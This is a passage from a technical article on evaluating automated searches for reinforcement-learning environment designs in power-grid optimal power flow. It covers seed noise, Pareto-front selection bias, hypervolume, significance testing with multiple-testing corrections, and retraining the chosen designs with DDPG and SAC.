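| Voltage Control | Reduce power losses | 14 | The front beat the baseline designs by several standard deviations |
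| Reactive Power Market | Reduce the combined cost of losses and purchased reactive power | 10 | The front was better or equal |
| Maximize Renewables | Feed in as much renewable power as possible | 18 | The front was better or equal |

In Economic Dispatch, the baseline designs with low penalty weights lost by the largest margin. In Load Shedding, however, all five baseline designs ended up close together at the end of the front with low costs and many broken limits. Changing the penalty weight barely moved them, so an engineer who tuned only that weight would have seen only a small part of the trade-off. At the other end of the front, agents found valid settings in about 7% more situations than the conventional solver.

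No baseline design beat the front on any of the five problems. But the comparison was uneven, because the search could pick from 100 configurations while the baseline had only five versions. The baseline design also relied entirely on realistic states, which Wolgast had made scarce, and it came from experiments with 25 to 50 times as much training. The results therefore support the search when training is short and data is limited. Wolgast later retrained chosen designs for two of the problems with more data and longer runs.

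### How seed noise changes dominance

Wolgast plotted the front for Economic Dispatch with a cross showing the average standard deviation of the scores. The cross helps readers judge individual points, but whether one point dominates another depends on comparing them on two measures, and noise can change either comparison.

Suppose one design is truly better than another by 0.02 on both objectives. Each objective has a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, and each design is run with three seeds. The difference between the two designs' averages then has a standard error of 0.03 · √(2/3) = 0.0245. The true advantage is 0.82 standard errors, so the better design has the better average on either objective alone about 79% of the time. If the errors on the two objectives are independent, it has the better average on both 0.793² ≈ 63% of the time.

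In another 33% of cases, each design wins on one objective, so neither dominates. In the remaining 4%, the worse design appears to dominate the better one. With ten seeds per design, the better design would appear to dominate 87% of the time, and reaching 95% would take 18 seeds.

The errors may not be independent. If runs that do badly on one objective also tend to do badly on the other, the errors are positively correlated, and the 63% could rise as high as 79%. If runs that happen to cut costs also tend to break more limits, the errors are negatively correlated, and the figure could fall to 59%.

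A claim of dominance is therefore only as reliable as its weaker comparison. For example, *EnvOpt* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that do office work. A coding agent reorganized the files and tools these agents used, rather than training the agents themselves, to cut costs without lowering the pass rate. On 200 test tasks, the new environment cut the cost of using the model Claude Opus 5 from $236 to $75 and raised its average pass rate over three runs from 33.8% to 35.2%. The new environment dominates the old one on these averages. The saving is too large to doubt, but the gain in pass rate is fewer than three tasks per run and could easily be chance.

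The number of runs needed to identify a front grows in the same way as for comparing two designs. *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (2025) proves that the number of samples one algorithm needs has a bound that depends on σ²/Δ², where σ measures the noise and Δ measures how far a configuration is from joining or leaving the front. Configurations near the front therefore need many more runs than clearly poor ones.

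### Why a front of noisy averages looks too good

A configuration's measured score is its true performance plus an error. A front keeps the configurations with the best measured scores, which tend to have favourable errors. The front therefore looks better than it would if an engineer trained the same configurations again.

Noise alone can create a front that looks like a trade-off between cost and broken limits, even when no trade-off exists. For example, 100 configurations could have the same true performance on both objectives and differ only by independent measurement errors. If they are sorted by measured cost, from lowest to highest, the first is always on the front. The second is on the front if it breaks fewer limits than the first, which has a probability of 1/2. The third must break fewer limits than both of them, which has a probability of 1/3, and so on. The expected number of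 configurations on the front is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

In the same example, with three seeds per configuration, the luckiest of the 100 configurations typically appears about 1.4 seed spreads better than its true performance on one objective. The configuration that is luckiest on both objectives at once typically appears about 0.8 seed spreads better on each. The effect is usually smaller in a real search, because many configurations are too poor for luck to put them on the front.

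Luck therefore can't easily explain the result in Voltage Control, where the front led by several standard deviations. It more plausibly explains small leads, and especially results at the ends of a front. The configuration with the lowest measured invalid share is always on the front, whatever its cost, so its position depends on one noisy score. In Load Shedding, the 7% advantage over the conventional solver comes from that end of the front and is probably somewhat too high.

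Configurations that score well by luck can also misdirect the search. Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn (2025) point out in *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* that genetic algorithms such as NSGA-II, the predecessor of NSGA-III, keep their best configurations and generate new ones from them. An overrated configuration that is never retested can stay on the front permanently and pass its settings on to new configurations.

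Budszuhn and colleagues propose giving extra runs only to configurations that might or might not dominate a member of the current front. Their method estimates the probability that a configuration does so, and tests it again only if that probability is neither very low nor very high. When a configuration has only one result, the method uses the typical size of errors from other configurations.

They compared this method with three alternatives on mathematical test problems, allowing 50,000 evaluations per search. One alternative gave every configuration a fixed number of evaluations, as Wolgast did with three seeds. The best approach depended on the shape of the noise. With bell-curve noise, the fixed number of evaluations did best in 280 of 1,980 cases. With noise that could make a result much worse but only slightly better, it did best in 1,614 of 3,600, more often than any other approach.

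The second kind of noise is probably closer to the grid results. Most trained agents perform similarly, but a few fail badly, as two of the dispatch agents did in the 2024 study. This makes Wolgast's fixed three seeds easier to defend. However, a design that fails in one run out of five has about a 51% chance of not failing in any of three runs. It would then look better than its average and might reach the front.

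### Retraining the winners

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) measured how much the score of the best program found by a search falls on new seeds. A language model wrote the programs, which determined an agent's observations and rewards. It produced 30 candidates for each task, revising earlier ones based on their results, and each candidate's score was its average success rate over three seeds.

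They then retrained the best candidate with ten seeds. Its success rate fell from 55% to 48% on a task where a four-legged robot has to recover from pushes, and from 67% to 45% on one where a robot arm follows a moving target. Retraining lasted as long as the original training on both tasks, so selection is a likely reason for the drop, although chance differences between seeds also contribute. Scores rose on two of the three grid-world tasks for which they retrained a winner, but retraining was longer there, so those results are weak evidence about selection.

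The search still did better than luck alone would explain. Jaswal and colleagues also had the language model write 30 candidates independently, without feedback. The best of these also benefited from selection, but it did far worse than the search's winner on all four tasks where they made this comparison.

A search can still choose the right configuration when scores are inflated, because their order stays the same if luck inflates all the leading scores equally. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) studied a more serious problem than inflation, in which a search abandons a good configuration for one that only looks better. They reanalysed seven large collections of tuning results from supervised learning, where the noise comes mainly from limited validation data rather than seeds.

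A search counted as overtuned if a configuration it had earlier ranked best did better on test data than its final choice. Among searches that had found some real improvement, about 60% showed no overtuning, while about 10% ended with a choice worse than the default or first configuration. Overtuning was almost absent in one collection but affected more than half of the searches in others.

An engineer can correct a front by retraining each of its configurations with new seeds and testing the agents on new data. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) recommends a version of this, evaluating each front again on test data. Retraining ten configurations with ten new seeds each would take 100 runs, a third of the number Wolgast used to search for designs for one grid problem.

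Some of the retrained configurations will probably dominate others. Dropping the dominated ones would reintroduce selection bias, because it would use the new errors to choose which configurations to report. Reporting every retrained configuration, including those no longer on the front, avoids this bias.

### Hypervolume

Researchers often compare fronts by their hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the outcomes that a front dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point that is worse than every configuration on both objectives. A larger area is better.

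Here is an invented front with two configurations and a reference point at an invalid share of 0.5 and a mean error of 6 euros:

| Configuration | Invalid share | Mean error | Area up to the reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4 | (0.5 − 0.1) · (6 − 4) = 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | (0.5 − 0.3) · (6 − 2) = 0.8 |

The two rectangles overlap in an area of (0.5 − 0.3) · (6 − 4) = 0.4, which should count only once. The hypervolume is therefore 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2. Removing either configuration would reduce the hypervolume by 0.4, so the two configurations contribute equally.

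This depends on the reference point. If it moves to an invalid share of 1, the hypervolume becomes 3.2. Removing A would still reduce the hypervolume by 0.4, but removing B would now reduce it by 1.4. A search that maximized hypervolume would give far more weight to B than to A, although neither configuration has changed.

The invalid share can be no worse than 1, but the mean error has no upper limit, so the choice of reference point for the grid is partly arbitrary. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, advises placing it close to the observed results. In Watanabe's example, one objective varies over a tiny part of the scale, so a top-1% result on it barely changes the hypervolume, while a top-1% result on the other objective multiplies the hypervolume by about 11.

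Hypervolume is also optimistic because it is calculated from optimistic scores. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) used random search to tune a model that classifies loan applicants, with two measures of accuracy as the objectives. They selected a front on validation data, then measured the same configurations on test data. Some configurations now dominated others, so Feurer and colleagues calculated two hypervolumes. The optimistic one drops the dominated configurations, and the pessimistic one allows for a user who picks one of them.

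| Hypervolume | After 200 configurations | After 500 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Test data, optimistic | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Test data, pessimistic | 0.606 | 0.572 |

The validation hypervolume never falls as a search continues, because new configurations cannot reduce the area the front covers. Here, the longer search looked better on validation data but made it easier to choose a bad configuration. These figures come from one search on a small dataset, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

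### Attainment surfaces and repeated searches

Retraining corrects the scores of the configurations that a search found, but another search might have found different ones. Wolgast ran one search per problem, and the result of each search depends on the 50 random configurations at the start, the training seeds and the genetic algorithm's random changes.

An attainment surface shows how much fronts vary between repeated searches. For any pair of targets, such as an invalid share of at most 5% and a mean error of at most 3 euros, the experimenter counts how many searches found a configuration that meets both. The 50% attainment surface is the boundary of the target pairs that at least half of the searches met.

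Suppose an engineer repeats a grid search five times. Among configurations with an invalid share of at most 5%, the five searches' lowest mean errors are 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 3.1 and 4.0 euros. Three of the five searches reached 2.5 euros or less, so the 50% surface passes through 2.5 euros at an invalid share of 5%. Repeating this for other invalid shares traces the whole surface. Watanabe suggests drawing the 25% and 75% surfaces around it as a band, which a plot of a single front can't show.

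Repeated searches can produce very different results. Jaswal and colleagues ran theirs five times on each of three grid-world tasks. On the two easier tasks, every search found a design with a success rate of at least 87%. On the hardest, two searches reached 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%. Their main results for that task come from the search that reached 76%, so a reader who saw only those results would greatly overestimate the method's reliability.

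The choice of search algorithm can affect this variation. *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tuned controllers for electric motors and found that random search varied most between repetitions, particularly with few trials. After 30 trials, the fronts from one Bayesian method contained 11.6 configurations on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Fronts of similar size can still contain different trade-offs, but the paper makes a good case for judging a search by its whole front.

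Repeated searches also let the experimenter test whether one search method, or one search space, is better than another. The experimenter runs each several times, retrains the configurations on every front and calculates all the hypervolumes with the same reference point. A permutation test can then compare the two groups of hypervolumes. Each search counts as one observation, however many agents it trained. With three searches per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. With four per method, it is 2/70, or about 0.03, so a significant result at the 0.05 level requires at least four searches per method.

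Two sets of fronts can have similar hypervolumes but differ in shape, for example if one method finds cheap designs and the other finds safe ones. *Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (2016) describes a test that compares how often each method attains each pair of targets. It resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions.

Few researchers have enough computing time to repeat a search many times. Dierkes and colleagues ran each of their searches five times and retrained every winner with ten new seeds, but they combined their objectives into one score, so they did not have to compare Pareto fronts. For one of Wolgast's grid problems, four searches with each of two methods would take 2,400 runs before any retraining, compared with 1,500 for the entire original study. An engineer who only needs a good design for one grid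 can skip the repeated searches, because retraining both the chosen design and the baseline is enough to compare them.

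## Which grid design decisions passed the tests

A Pareto front identifies good configurations but doesn't show why they are good. A configuration might be on the front because of its reward, its observations or its training data, and some of its settings may make no difference. Wolgast compared good configurations with poor ones to find which decisions mattered, using all 500 configurations tried in the searches on the five grid problems.

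### Good and poor configurations

The method divides each problem's 100 configurations into a good group and a poor group. For each design decision, it then tests whether the settings differ between the groups. For example, if every configuration in the good group gives the agent voltage magnitudes and only half of those in the poor group do, voltage magnitudes probably help.

Wolgast divided the configurations in four ways:

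| Criterion | Good group | Poor group |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Configurations that no other dominates | Dominated configurations |
| Validity | The 20% with the lowest invalid share | The other 80% |
| Optimization | The 20% with the lowest mean error in cost | The other 80% |
| Utopia | The 20% with the lowest sum of the two measures, after normalizing both | The other 80% |

A configuration can rank in the top 20% on validity and still have very high costs, so a setting that is common in that group isn't necessarily a good choice overall. The 20% cut-off is arbitrary, but Wolgast reports that changing it barely affected the general results.

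The method comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its output. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, trace it to environmental research that Spear and Hornberger published in 1980. In an early account, the systems analyst Young gave the example of running an economic model many times with random parameters, then sorting the runs by whether they produced stagflation (high inflation and unemployment in a stagnant economy). A parameter counts as important if its values differ significantly between the two groups.

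Raguet and Marrel distinguish between what makes an outcome fall in a region of interest and what makes outcomes vary within that region. Wolgast's tests cover only what makes an outcome fall in the region. A decision could determine whether a grid design reaches the top 20% but have no effect on how the designs in the top 20% compare with each other.

### Chi-squared for yes-or-no decisions

For decisions with separate options, Wolgast used the chi-squared test. In an invented example, 18 of the 20 good configurations include line loads in the observations, compared with 44 of the 80 poor ones. That makes 62 of all 100. If line loads made no difference, about 62% of each group should include them, which gives the expected counts in this table:

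| | Good: observed | Good: expected | Poor: observed | Poor: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With line loads | 18 | 12.4 | 44 | 49.6 |
| Without line loads | 2 | 7.6 | 36 | 30.4 |

The test squares the gap between each observed count and its expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Every gap here is 5.6, so χ² = 31.36/12.4 + 31.36/7.6 + 31.36/49.6 + 31.36/30.4 ≈ 8.3. With two groups and two options, the test has one degree of freedom, because the totals and any one count determine the other three. If the decision had no effect, χ² would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 8.3 about 0.4% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.004.

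These probabilities are approximate, and the usual advice is not to rely on them when an expected count is below 5. This could be a problem for the Pareto criterion, because a front may contain few configurations. If 8 of the 100 configurations were on the front and half of the 100 included line loads, two of the expected counts would be 4. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible arrangements, much as a permutation test does.

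### Welch's test for continuous decisions

For decisions on a continuous scale, such as the share of realistic training data, Wolgast compared the two groups' averages with Welch's t-test. Each configuration counts as one observation, and the scores of its three runs only determine which group it is in.

Suppose the good group averages 30% realistic data, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the poor group averages 45%, with a standard deviation of 28. Then

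t = (45 − 30) / √(20²/20 + 28²/80) = 2.75

with about 40 degrees of freedom. This exceeds the threshold of 2.02, and the p-value is about 0.009.

Welch's test can miss a decision whose best value is in the middle of its range. Suppose the good configurations all have penalty weights between 0.4 and 0.6, while the poor ones have weights spread evenly above and below that range. Both groups average 0.5, so the test finds no difference, even though the penalty weight determines whether a configuration is good or poor.

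Spear and Hornberger's version would detect this. It uses the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. Half of the poor configurations and none of the good ones lie below a weight of 0.4, so the distance is at least 0.5. With groups of 20 and 80, a distance above about 0.34 is significant at the 0.05 level. Raguet and Marrel consider this distance particularly unsuitable for decisions without a natural order, so an engineer would still need a test such as chi-squared for those.

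Testing one decision at a time can also miss interactions, as Spear and Hornberger acknowledged. Suppose line loads improve performance when the penalty weight is high and hurt it equally when the weight is low. The good group might then consist of ten configurations with line loads and a high weight, and ten with no line loads and a low weight. If half of the poor group also includes line loads, χ² is zero, even though adding or removing line loads would change the performance of every configuration.

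### Fisher's method for combining problems

Wolgast also tested the five problems together to find out which decisions matter for optimal power flow in general. Each problem contributes 20 good configurations under the validity, optimization and utopia criteria. Under the Pareto criterion, the number depends on the size of the problem's Pareto front, so pooling the configurations would give more weight to problems with larger fronts. Wolgast therefore combined the problems' separate p-values for this criterion using Fisher's method. He doesn't specify whether he also used it for the other three.

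If a decision has no effect, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Fisher's method uses this to calculate how surprising a set of *k* independent p-values is as a whole:

X = −2 · (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₖ)

If the decision has no effect on any problem, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, or 10 for five problems. Suppose the five p-values are 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20. None is significant, but X is 20.9, which exceeds the threshold of 18.3. The combined p-value is only 0.022 because five p-values of 0.2 or less would rarely occur together if the decision had no effect.

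The p-values in the formula are two-sided, so they don't show whether the decision helped or hurt. The combined result would still be 0.022 if line loads were more common among the good configurations in three problems and less common in the other two. An alternative, Stouffer's method, converts each p-value into a *z* value whose sign shows the direction of the effect, then divides the sum of these values by the square root of their number. It gives a p-value of 0.0006 if all five effects have the same direction, and 0.50 if the effects with p-values of 0.10 and 0.15 are reversed.

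A significant result from Fisher's method means only that the decision probably matters in at least one problem. One strong result can be enough, since one p-value of 0.0001 and four of 0.5 give a combined p-value of 0.008.

### The decisions that passed

Across the five problems, Wolgast found between two and five significant decisions for each criterion. The search had varied 14 of the 15 decisions in the paper, since every episode had one action. The main findings were:

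| Design decision | Result across the five problems |
|---|---|
| Measuring cost as a change from the initial state ("Diff-Objective") | Helped under nearly all criteria |
| Scaling outputs to the power currently available ("Autoscaling") | Helped under nearly all criteria |
| Penalty weight | High weights reduced broken limits but raised costs |
| Share of realistic training data | Low shares were more common on the front |
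| Shares of normally and uniformly distributed data | Not significant |
| Line loads and voltage magnitudes in the observations | Helped, especially in respecting limits |

Wolgast recommends considering Diff-Objective and Autoscaling for any optimal power flow environment, because the evidence comes from five problems and 1,500 training runs. But the tests compare the 500 configurations, not the individual runs.

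The result for training data is harder to apply. The three shares add up to 100%, so reducing the share of realistic data means using more random data, but the tests didn't show which kind of random data is better. The answer may depend on the grid. A high share of uniformly distributed data seemed to help in Economic Dispatch but seemed to hurt in the Reactive Power Market. Fisher's method can't distinguish opposite effects like these from consistent ones.

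Load Shedding showed a different pattern from the other problems. Performance was better when the share of realistic data was low or the share of either kind of random data was high. A small bonus for valid settings helped keep costs low, and a high penalty weight helped agents respect the limits. Diff-Objective and Autoscaling had no clear benefit.

One possible reason is that the cost in Load Shedding depends only on the agent's own cuts and their prices, so Diff-Objective may have little to subtract. In Voltage Control, some power losses occur whatever the agent does. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the cost in Economic Dispatch also depends only on the agent's settings and prices, and the design Wolgast built from the best configurations there uses Diff-Objective.

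The baseline agents in Load Shedding broke many limits even with a high penalty weight. Wolgast concludes that the training data must explain why the searched designs did better. That is plausible, but the baseline also lacked redundant observations and a bonus for valid settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

### Differences from the 2024 study

In the 2024 study, Wolgast and Nieße found that agents trained on realistic data clearly beat those trained on random data, and they recommended leaving out redundant observations. The 2025 results point the other way on both decisions. The two studies differed in several respects that could explain this:

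| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic states for training | 28,416 | 7,000 |
| Training steps per run | 1 or 2 million | 40,000 |
| Training data | One kind only | Mixtures of three kinds |
| Redundant observations | All or none | Five categories, each chosen separately |

The smaller supply of realistic data is an obvious explanation, and Wolgast limits his conclusion to cases where such data is scarce. However, training was also much shorter in the 2025 study, so an agent trained only on realistic data saw each state about 6 times, compared with about 35 or 70 times in the 2024 study. If repetition were the main problem, random data should have had a larger advantage in 2024.

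Using mixtures probably matters more. In the 2024 study, agents trained on uniformly distributed data practised almost entirely on unsolvable states, whereas an agent trained on a mixture still practises on realistic situations. Both results can be correct if training works best when only some of the data is realistic. Wolgast and Nieße themselves suggested combining large artificial datasets with random noise.

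Wolgast later retrained one design for each of two problems, made by averaging that problem's best five configurations. These designs contain 35% and 36% realistic data, close to the third that an equal mixture would contain. The finding therefore supports adding random data to a small realistic dataset, but not replacing the realistic data entirely.

Training length is a good explanation for the results on redundant observations. An agent has much more time to learn to calculate line loads itself in a million steps than in 40,000, so supplying them should help more when training is short. Choosing the categories of observations separately may also have helped. The 2024 study added 490 observations at once in its dispatch problem. If line loads help but some of the other additions distract the agent, the effects could cancel out.

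An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by testing every combination of two amounts of realistic data, two training lengths and two shares of random data. With ten seeds for each of the eight combinations, it would take 80 runs per problem.

### False positives among 56 tests

Testing 14 decisions under four criteria takes 56 tests. If no decision had any effect, a threshold of 0.05 would produce 56 · 0.05 = 2.8 false positives on average, or 0.7 per criterion. Wolgast describes no correction for this.

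Each criterion had two to five significant decisions, so the total is between 8 and 20, well above the 2.8 expected by chance. Some decisions therefore very probably matter, but several of the individual findings could still be false. Two significant decisions under one criterion is weak evidence on its own, because 14 independent tests of decisions with no effect would produce two or more significant results about 15% of the time.

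Wolgast also tested each problem separately, which adds 280 tests and up to 14 expected false positives. The findings for Load Shedding come from these tests, so they are less certain than the findings across all five problems.

Wolgast left seven decisions out of the paper because their results were not noteworthy. Including them raises the number of tests across the five problems from 56 to 84, and the expected number of false positives from 2.8 to 4.2. A reader who sees only the 14 published decisions would overestimate how often the tests found an effect, and a correction for multiple testing based on 56 tests would be too weak.

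Several standard corrections exist. Here are invented p-values for 14 decisions tested under one criterion. The other eight p-values are all above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 0.0038 | 0.0071 |
| 3 | 0.0041 | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0036 | 0.0045 | 0.0143 |
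| 5 | 0.0160 | 0.0036 | 0.0050 | 0.0179 |
| 6 | 0.0400 | 0.0036 | 0.0056 | 0.0214 |

Without a correction, all six decisions are significant.

Two decisions pass the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests (0.05/14 ≈ 0.0036). The correction keeps the probability of any false positives at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

Three decisions pass under Holm's method, which gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

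False-discovery control allows some false findings but limits their share. The usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with a threshold of *i* · 0.05/14. It accepts every decision up to the last rank at which the p-value is below its threshold. Five decisions pass. On average, at most 5% of the accepted findings are false, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

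Wolgast's tests are related in more complicated ways. For instance, the three data shares add up to 100%, so when one is high by chance, the others tend to be low. A stricter version of false-discovery control allows for any relationship between tests, but only the first decision in the table would pass it.

The best correction depends on what the engineer will do with the findings. False-discovery control suits an engineer choosing which decisions to test further, because a false positive wastes only some computing time. Holm's method is safer for a recommendation that others will follow without testing it.

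The Bonferroni threshold for all 56 tests is about 0.0009, so the line loads in the chi-squared example, with a p-value of 0.004, would fail it. Wolgast's summary plots show which settings were typical of the good groups but don't give p-values, so applying a correction requires the original data. Wolgast and Nieße (2025) released the results of every training run in *Accompanying data for publication*.

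### Inherited settings

None of these corrections accounts for dependence between configurations. The chi-squared test and Welch's test both assume that configurations are independent, but about half of them inherited their settings from earlier ones.

With the default settings, Optuna creates 90% of new configurations by crossover, which takes each setting at random from one of two parents. The rest start as copies of a single parent. Optuna then redraws each setting in every new configuration at random with probability 1/n, where n is the number of settings. In a search over about 20 decisions, a new configuration therefore gets one random setting on average and inherits the rest.

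A setting that has no effect can spread through the search alongside one that helps. Suppose one of the best random configurations combines Diff-Objective, which helps, with voltage angles, which have no effect. This configuration is likely to become a parent because it scores well, and some of its offspring inherit both settings and perform well because of Diff-Objective. Voltage angles then become more common in the good group and may appear significant in the test. Biologists call the same effect in evolution genetic hitchhiking.

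With random sampling, a useless setting can also appear in many good configurations by luck. The p-value accounts for that luck but not for inheritance, which makes the same lucky combination count several times. Suppose 7 of 10 good configurations and 18 of 40 poor ones include voltage angles, giving a χ² of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.16. In the extreme case where every configuration had an exact copy, the counts would be 14 of 20 and 36 of 80. This would double χ² to 4.0 and lower the p-value to 0.046, although the copies contain no new information about voltage angles.

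The actual effect is probably much smaller, because offspring mix the settings of two parents and the search was short. According to its source code, Optuna selects survivors from the current and previous generations combined. The first generation has no predecessor, so all 50 random configurations survive as possible parents. The remaining 50 configurations are their offspring, so the search includes only one round of breeding. If the algorithm chooses each parent by drawing two configurations at random and keeping the better one, the best random configuration would be a parent of about four of the 50 offspring, compared with about two for an average configuration. Useless settings could spread further in a longer search.

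Inheritance can also hide a useful decision. If nearly every later configuration in a search includes Autoscaling, the good and poor groups will both contain it, and the difference between them will shrink.

A simple check would be to repeat the tests on only the 50 random configurations from each problem. Their settings don't depend on earlier scores, so the usual p-values apply. The good group would have 10 configurations per problem instead of 20, and 50 instead of 100 across the five problems. The smaller groups would make real effects harder to detect, but the evidence for any decision that remained significant would be much more convincing.

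### Support from pooling, known effects and retraining

The best defence of the main findings is that they draw on five problems. If the proportions in the chi-squared example occurred in all five, the pooled counts would be 90 of 100 good configurations and 220 of 400 poor ones. χ² would be 41.6, with a p-value of about 1 in 10 billion. An effect that large and consistent would easily remain significant after correction for hundreds of tests, and inheritance would be unlikely to explain it.

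Each of the five problems also had its own search, so a useless setting that spread by luck in one was as likely to become rarer as more common in another. It would move in the same direction in all five only 1 time in 16. But Diff-Objective and Autoscaling showed no clear benefit in Load Shedding, so at best they helped consistently in the other four problems. A useless setting would move in the same direction in at least four of five problems 37.5% of the time. The evidence for these two decisions therefore depends on the size of the differences within each problem as well as the number of problems in which they helped.

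Agreement between the criteria adds less support because all four use the same configurations and scores, and the utopia score is the sum of the other two measures. A setting that reached the good group by luck under one criterion is therefore likely to reach it under another.

Wolgast also notes that the penalty weight result confirms a known trade-off. This shows that the method can detect a real effect, but not how often it reports a false one. The experimenter could measure that by adding several dummy decisions to the search, which are yes-or-no settings that have no effect on the environment, and counting how many test as significant. The dummies would be subject to the same inheritance and the same number of tests as the real decisions, and would need no extra training runs.

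Retraining a chosen design with new seeds avoids both the repeated testing and the inheritance. Wolgast did this for Economic Dispatch and Voltage Control, but compared whole designs rather than individual decisions. The new design differs from the baseline in 11 of the 15 decisions for Economic Dispatch and in 10 for Voltage Control. Any advantage could come from one of these differences or from a combination.

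Both new designs use Diff-Objective, line loads and transformer loads, which the baseline doesn't use, so retraining tests these decisions, at least in combination. It can't support Autoscaling, because the baseline uses that too, or adding voltage magnitudes, because neither new design includes them.

Young valued comparing good and poor groups mainly as a way to generate hypotheses for planned experiments. An engineer could run a small experiment with only one test, training one of the new designs with and without Diff-Objective on enough new seeds to detect a useful difference.

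## Whether a chosen design survives longer training and another algorithm

Wolgast's search trained every agent for only 40,000 steps, on a small set of realistic grid states and with one learning algorithm, DDPG. To check whether the results hold beyond these conditions, Wolgast built a new design for each of two problems and compared it with the baseline in much longer runs, with DDPG and a second algorithm.

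### Building and retraining the designs

Wolgast chose two problems for this test, Economic Dispatch and Voltage Control, because the search had clearly beaten the baseline there on both cost and broken limits. The results may therefore not apply to the other three problems, where the search had less of an advantage.

For each problem, Wolgast took the five configurations with the best utopia scores, averaged their continuous settings and used the most common option for each yes-or-no decision.

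| Design decision | Baseline | New design for Economic Dispatch | New design for Voltage Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for valid settings, *b* | 0 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Extra penalty for invalid settings, *q* | 0 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Share of the cost term kept when a limit is broken, ψ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Penalty weight, β | 0.5 for Economic Dispatch, 0.1 for Voltage Control | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Diff-Objective | No | Yes | Yes |
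| Realistic, normal and uniform states | 100%, 0%, 0% | 35.0%, 23.8%, 41.2% | 35.8%, 35.5%, 28.7% |
| Voltage angles | No | Yes | No |
| Line loads and transformer loads | No | Yes | Yes |

All the designs use Autoscaling and one action per episode, and all leave out voltage magnitudes and the power exchanged with the neighbouring grid.

Wolgast set every decision this way, including those that had shown no significant effect across the five problems, such as the shares of normally and uniformly distributed data. Some of the values look arbitrary. The bonus could range from 0 to 2, so the average of five random values would typically fall within 0.26 of 1. The new designs' bonuses of 0.88 and 0.97 are about what we would expect if the bonus made no difference. The penalty weight of 0.16 for Voltage Control is more informative, because it is 2.7 standard deviations below the average expected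 from random values.

The new runs lasted 500,000 steps and used the full training set of about 28,000 realistic states instead of 7,000. Wolgast tested the agents on the 20% of the data that the search had not used. Two problems, two designs, two algorithms and ten seeds required 80 runs totaling 40 million steps, two-thirds of the number in the entire search.

The larger training set meant the baseline was no longer held back by scarce data, as it had been earlier. The baseline also used the penalty weight that had worked best for it in the earlier runs.

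### Results with DDPG and SAC

The second algorithm was SAC (soft actor-critic). Like DDPG, it learns from stored experience, but it trains a policy that chooses actions partly at random.

| Problem | Algorithm | Lower cost error | Fewer broken limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage Control | DDPG | New design | New design |
| Voltage Control | SAC | New design | New design, but several runs were outliers |
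| Economic Dispatch | DDPG | New design | New design |
| Economic Dispatch | SAC | Baseline | New design, with almost no broken limits |

The new design dominated the baseline in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, Economic Dispatch with SAC, neither design dominated. Wolgast presented these results as learning curves, without formal tests.

With DDPG, the new designs kept their advantage in training 12.5 times as long and on data that had not been used to choose them. This is good evidence that the short runs were a reliable basis for choosing designs on these two problems. The results with SAC are weaker. Wolgast concludes that the search may have fitted the environment to DDPG, much as a model can overfit its training data.

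Wolgast leaves open why SAC gave up so much on cost in Economic Dispatch. One possible reason is that in that design even a tiny violation of a limit removes the bonus and adds the extra penalty, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.54 · (0.88 + 1.11) ≈ 1.07. DDPG learns a single action for each situation, which can be very close to the limit, where the cheapest valid settings often lie. SAC maximizes the average reward over randomly varied actions, so it earns more reward by staying further from the limit, even though this costs more.

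In the Voltage Control design, the jump is only 0.16 · (0.97 + 0.57) ≈ 0.25, and SAC kept costs low there. Retraining the Economic Dispatch design with SAC and without a bonus or extra penalty would test this explanation. SAC's settings may also matter, because Wolgast gave it the same learning rates and network sizes as DDPG.

### Finding the decisions responsible

Retraining showed that the new designs work as a whole, at least with DDPG, but it did not show which of their differences from the baseline make them work.

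An engineer could test the effect of each decision in the new design by returning one at a time to its baseline setting and retraining with new seeds. For Economic Dispatch, this takes nine variants, because the three data shares have to change together. Training the full design 30 times and each variant ten times would take 120 runs. At 500,000 steps per run, the total would be 60 million steps, as many as Wolgast's search used for all five problems. With a Bonferroni correction for nine tests, the experiment would have 80% power to detect an effect of about 1.3 times the spread across seeds.

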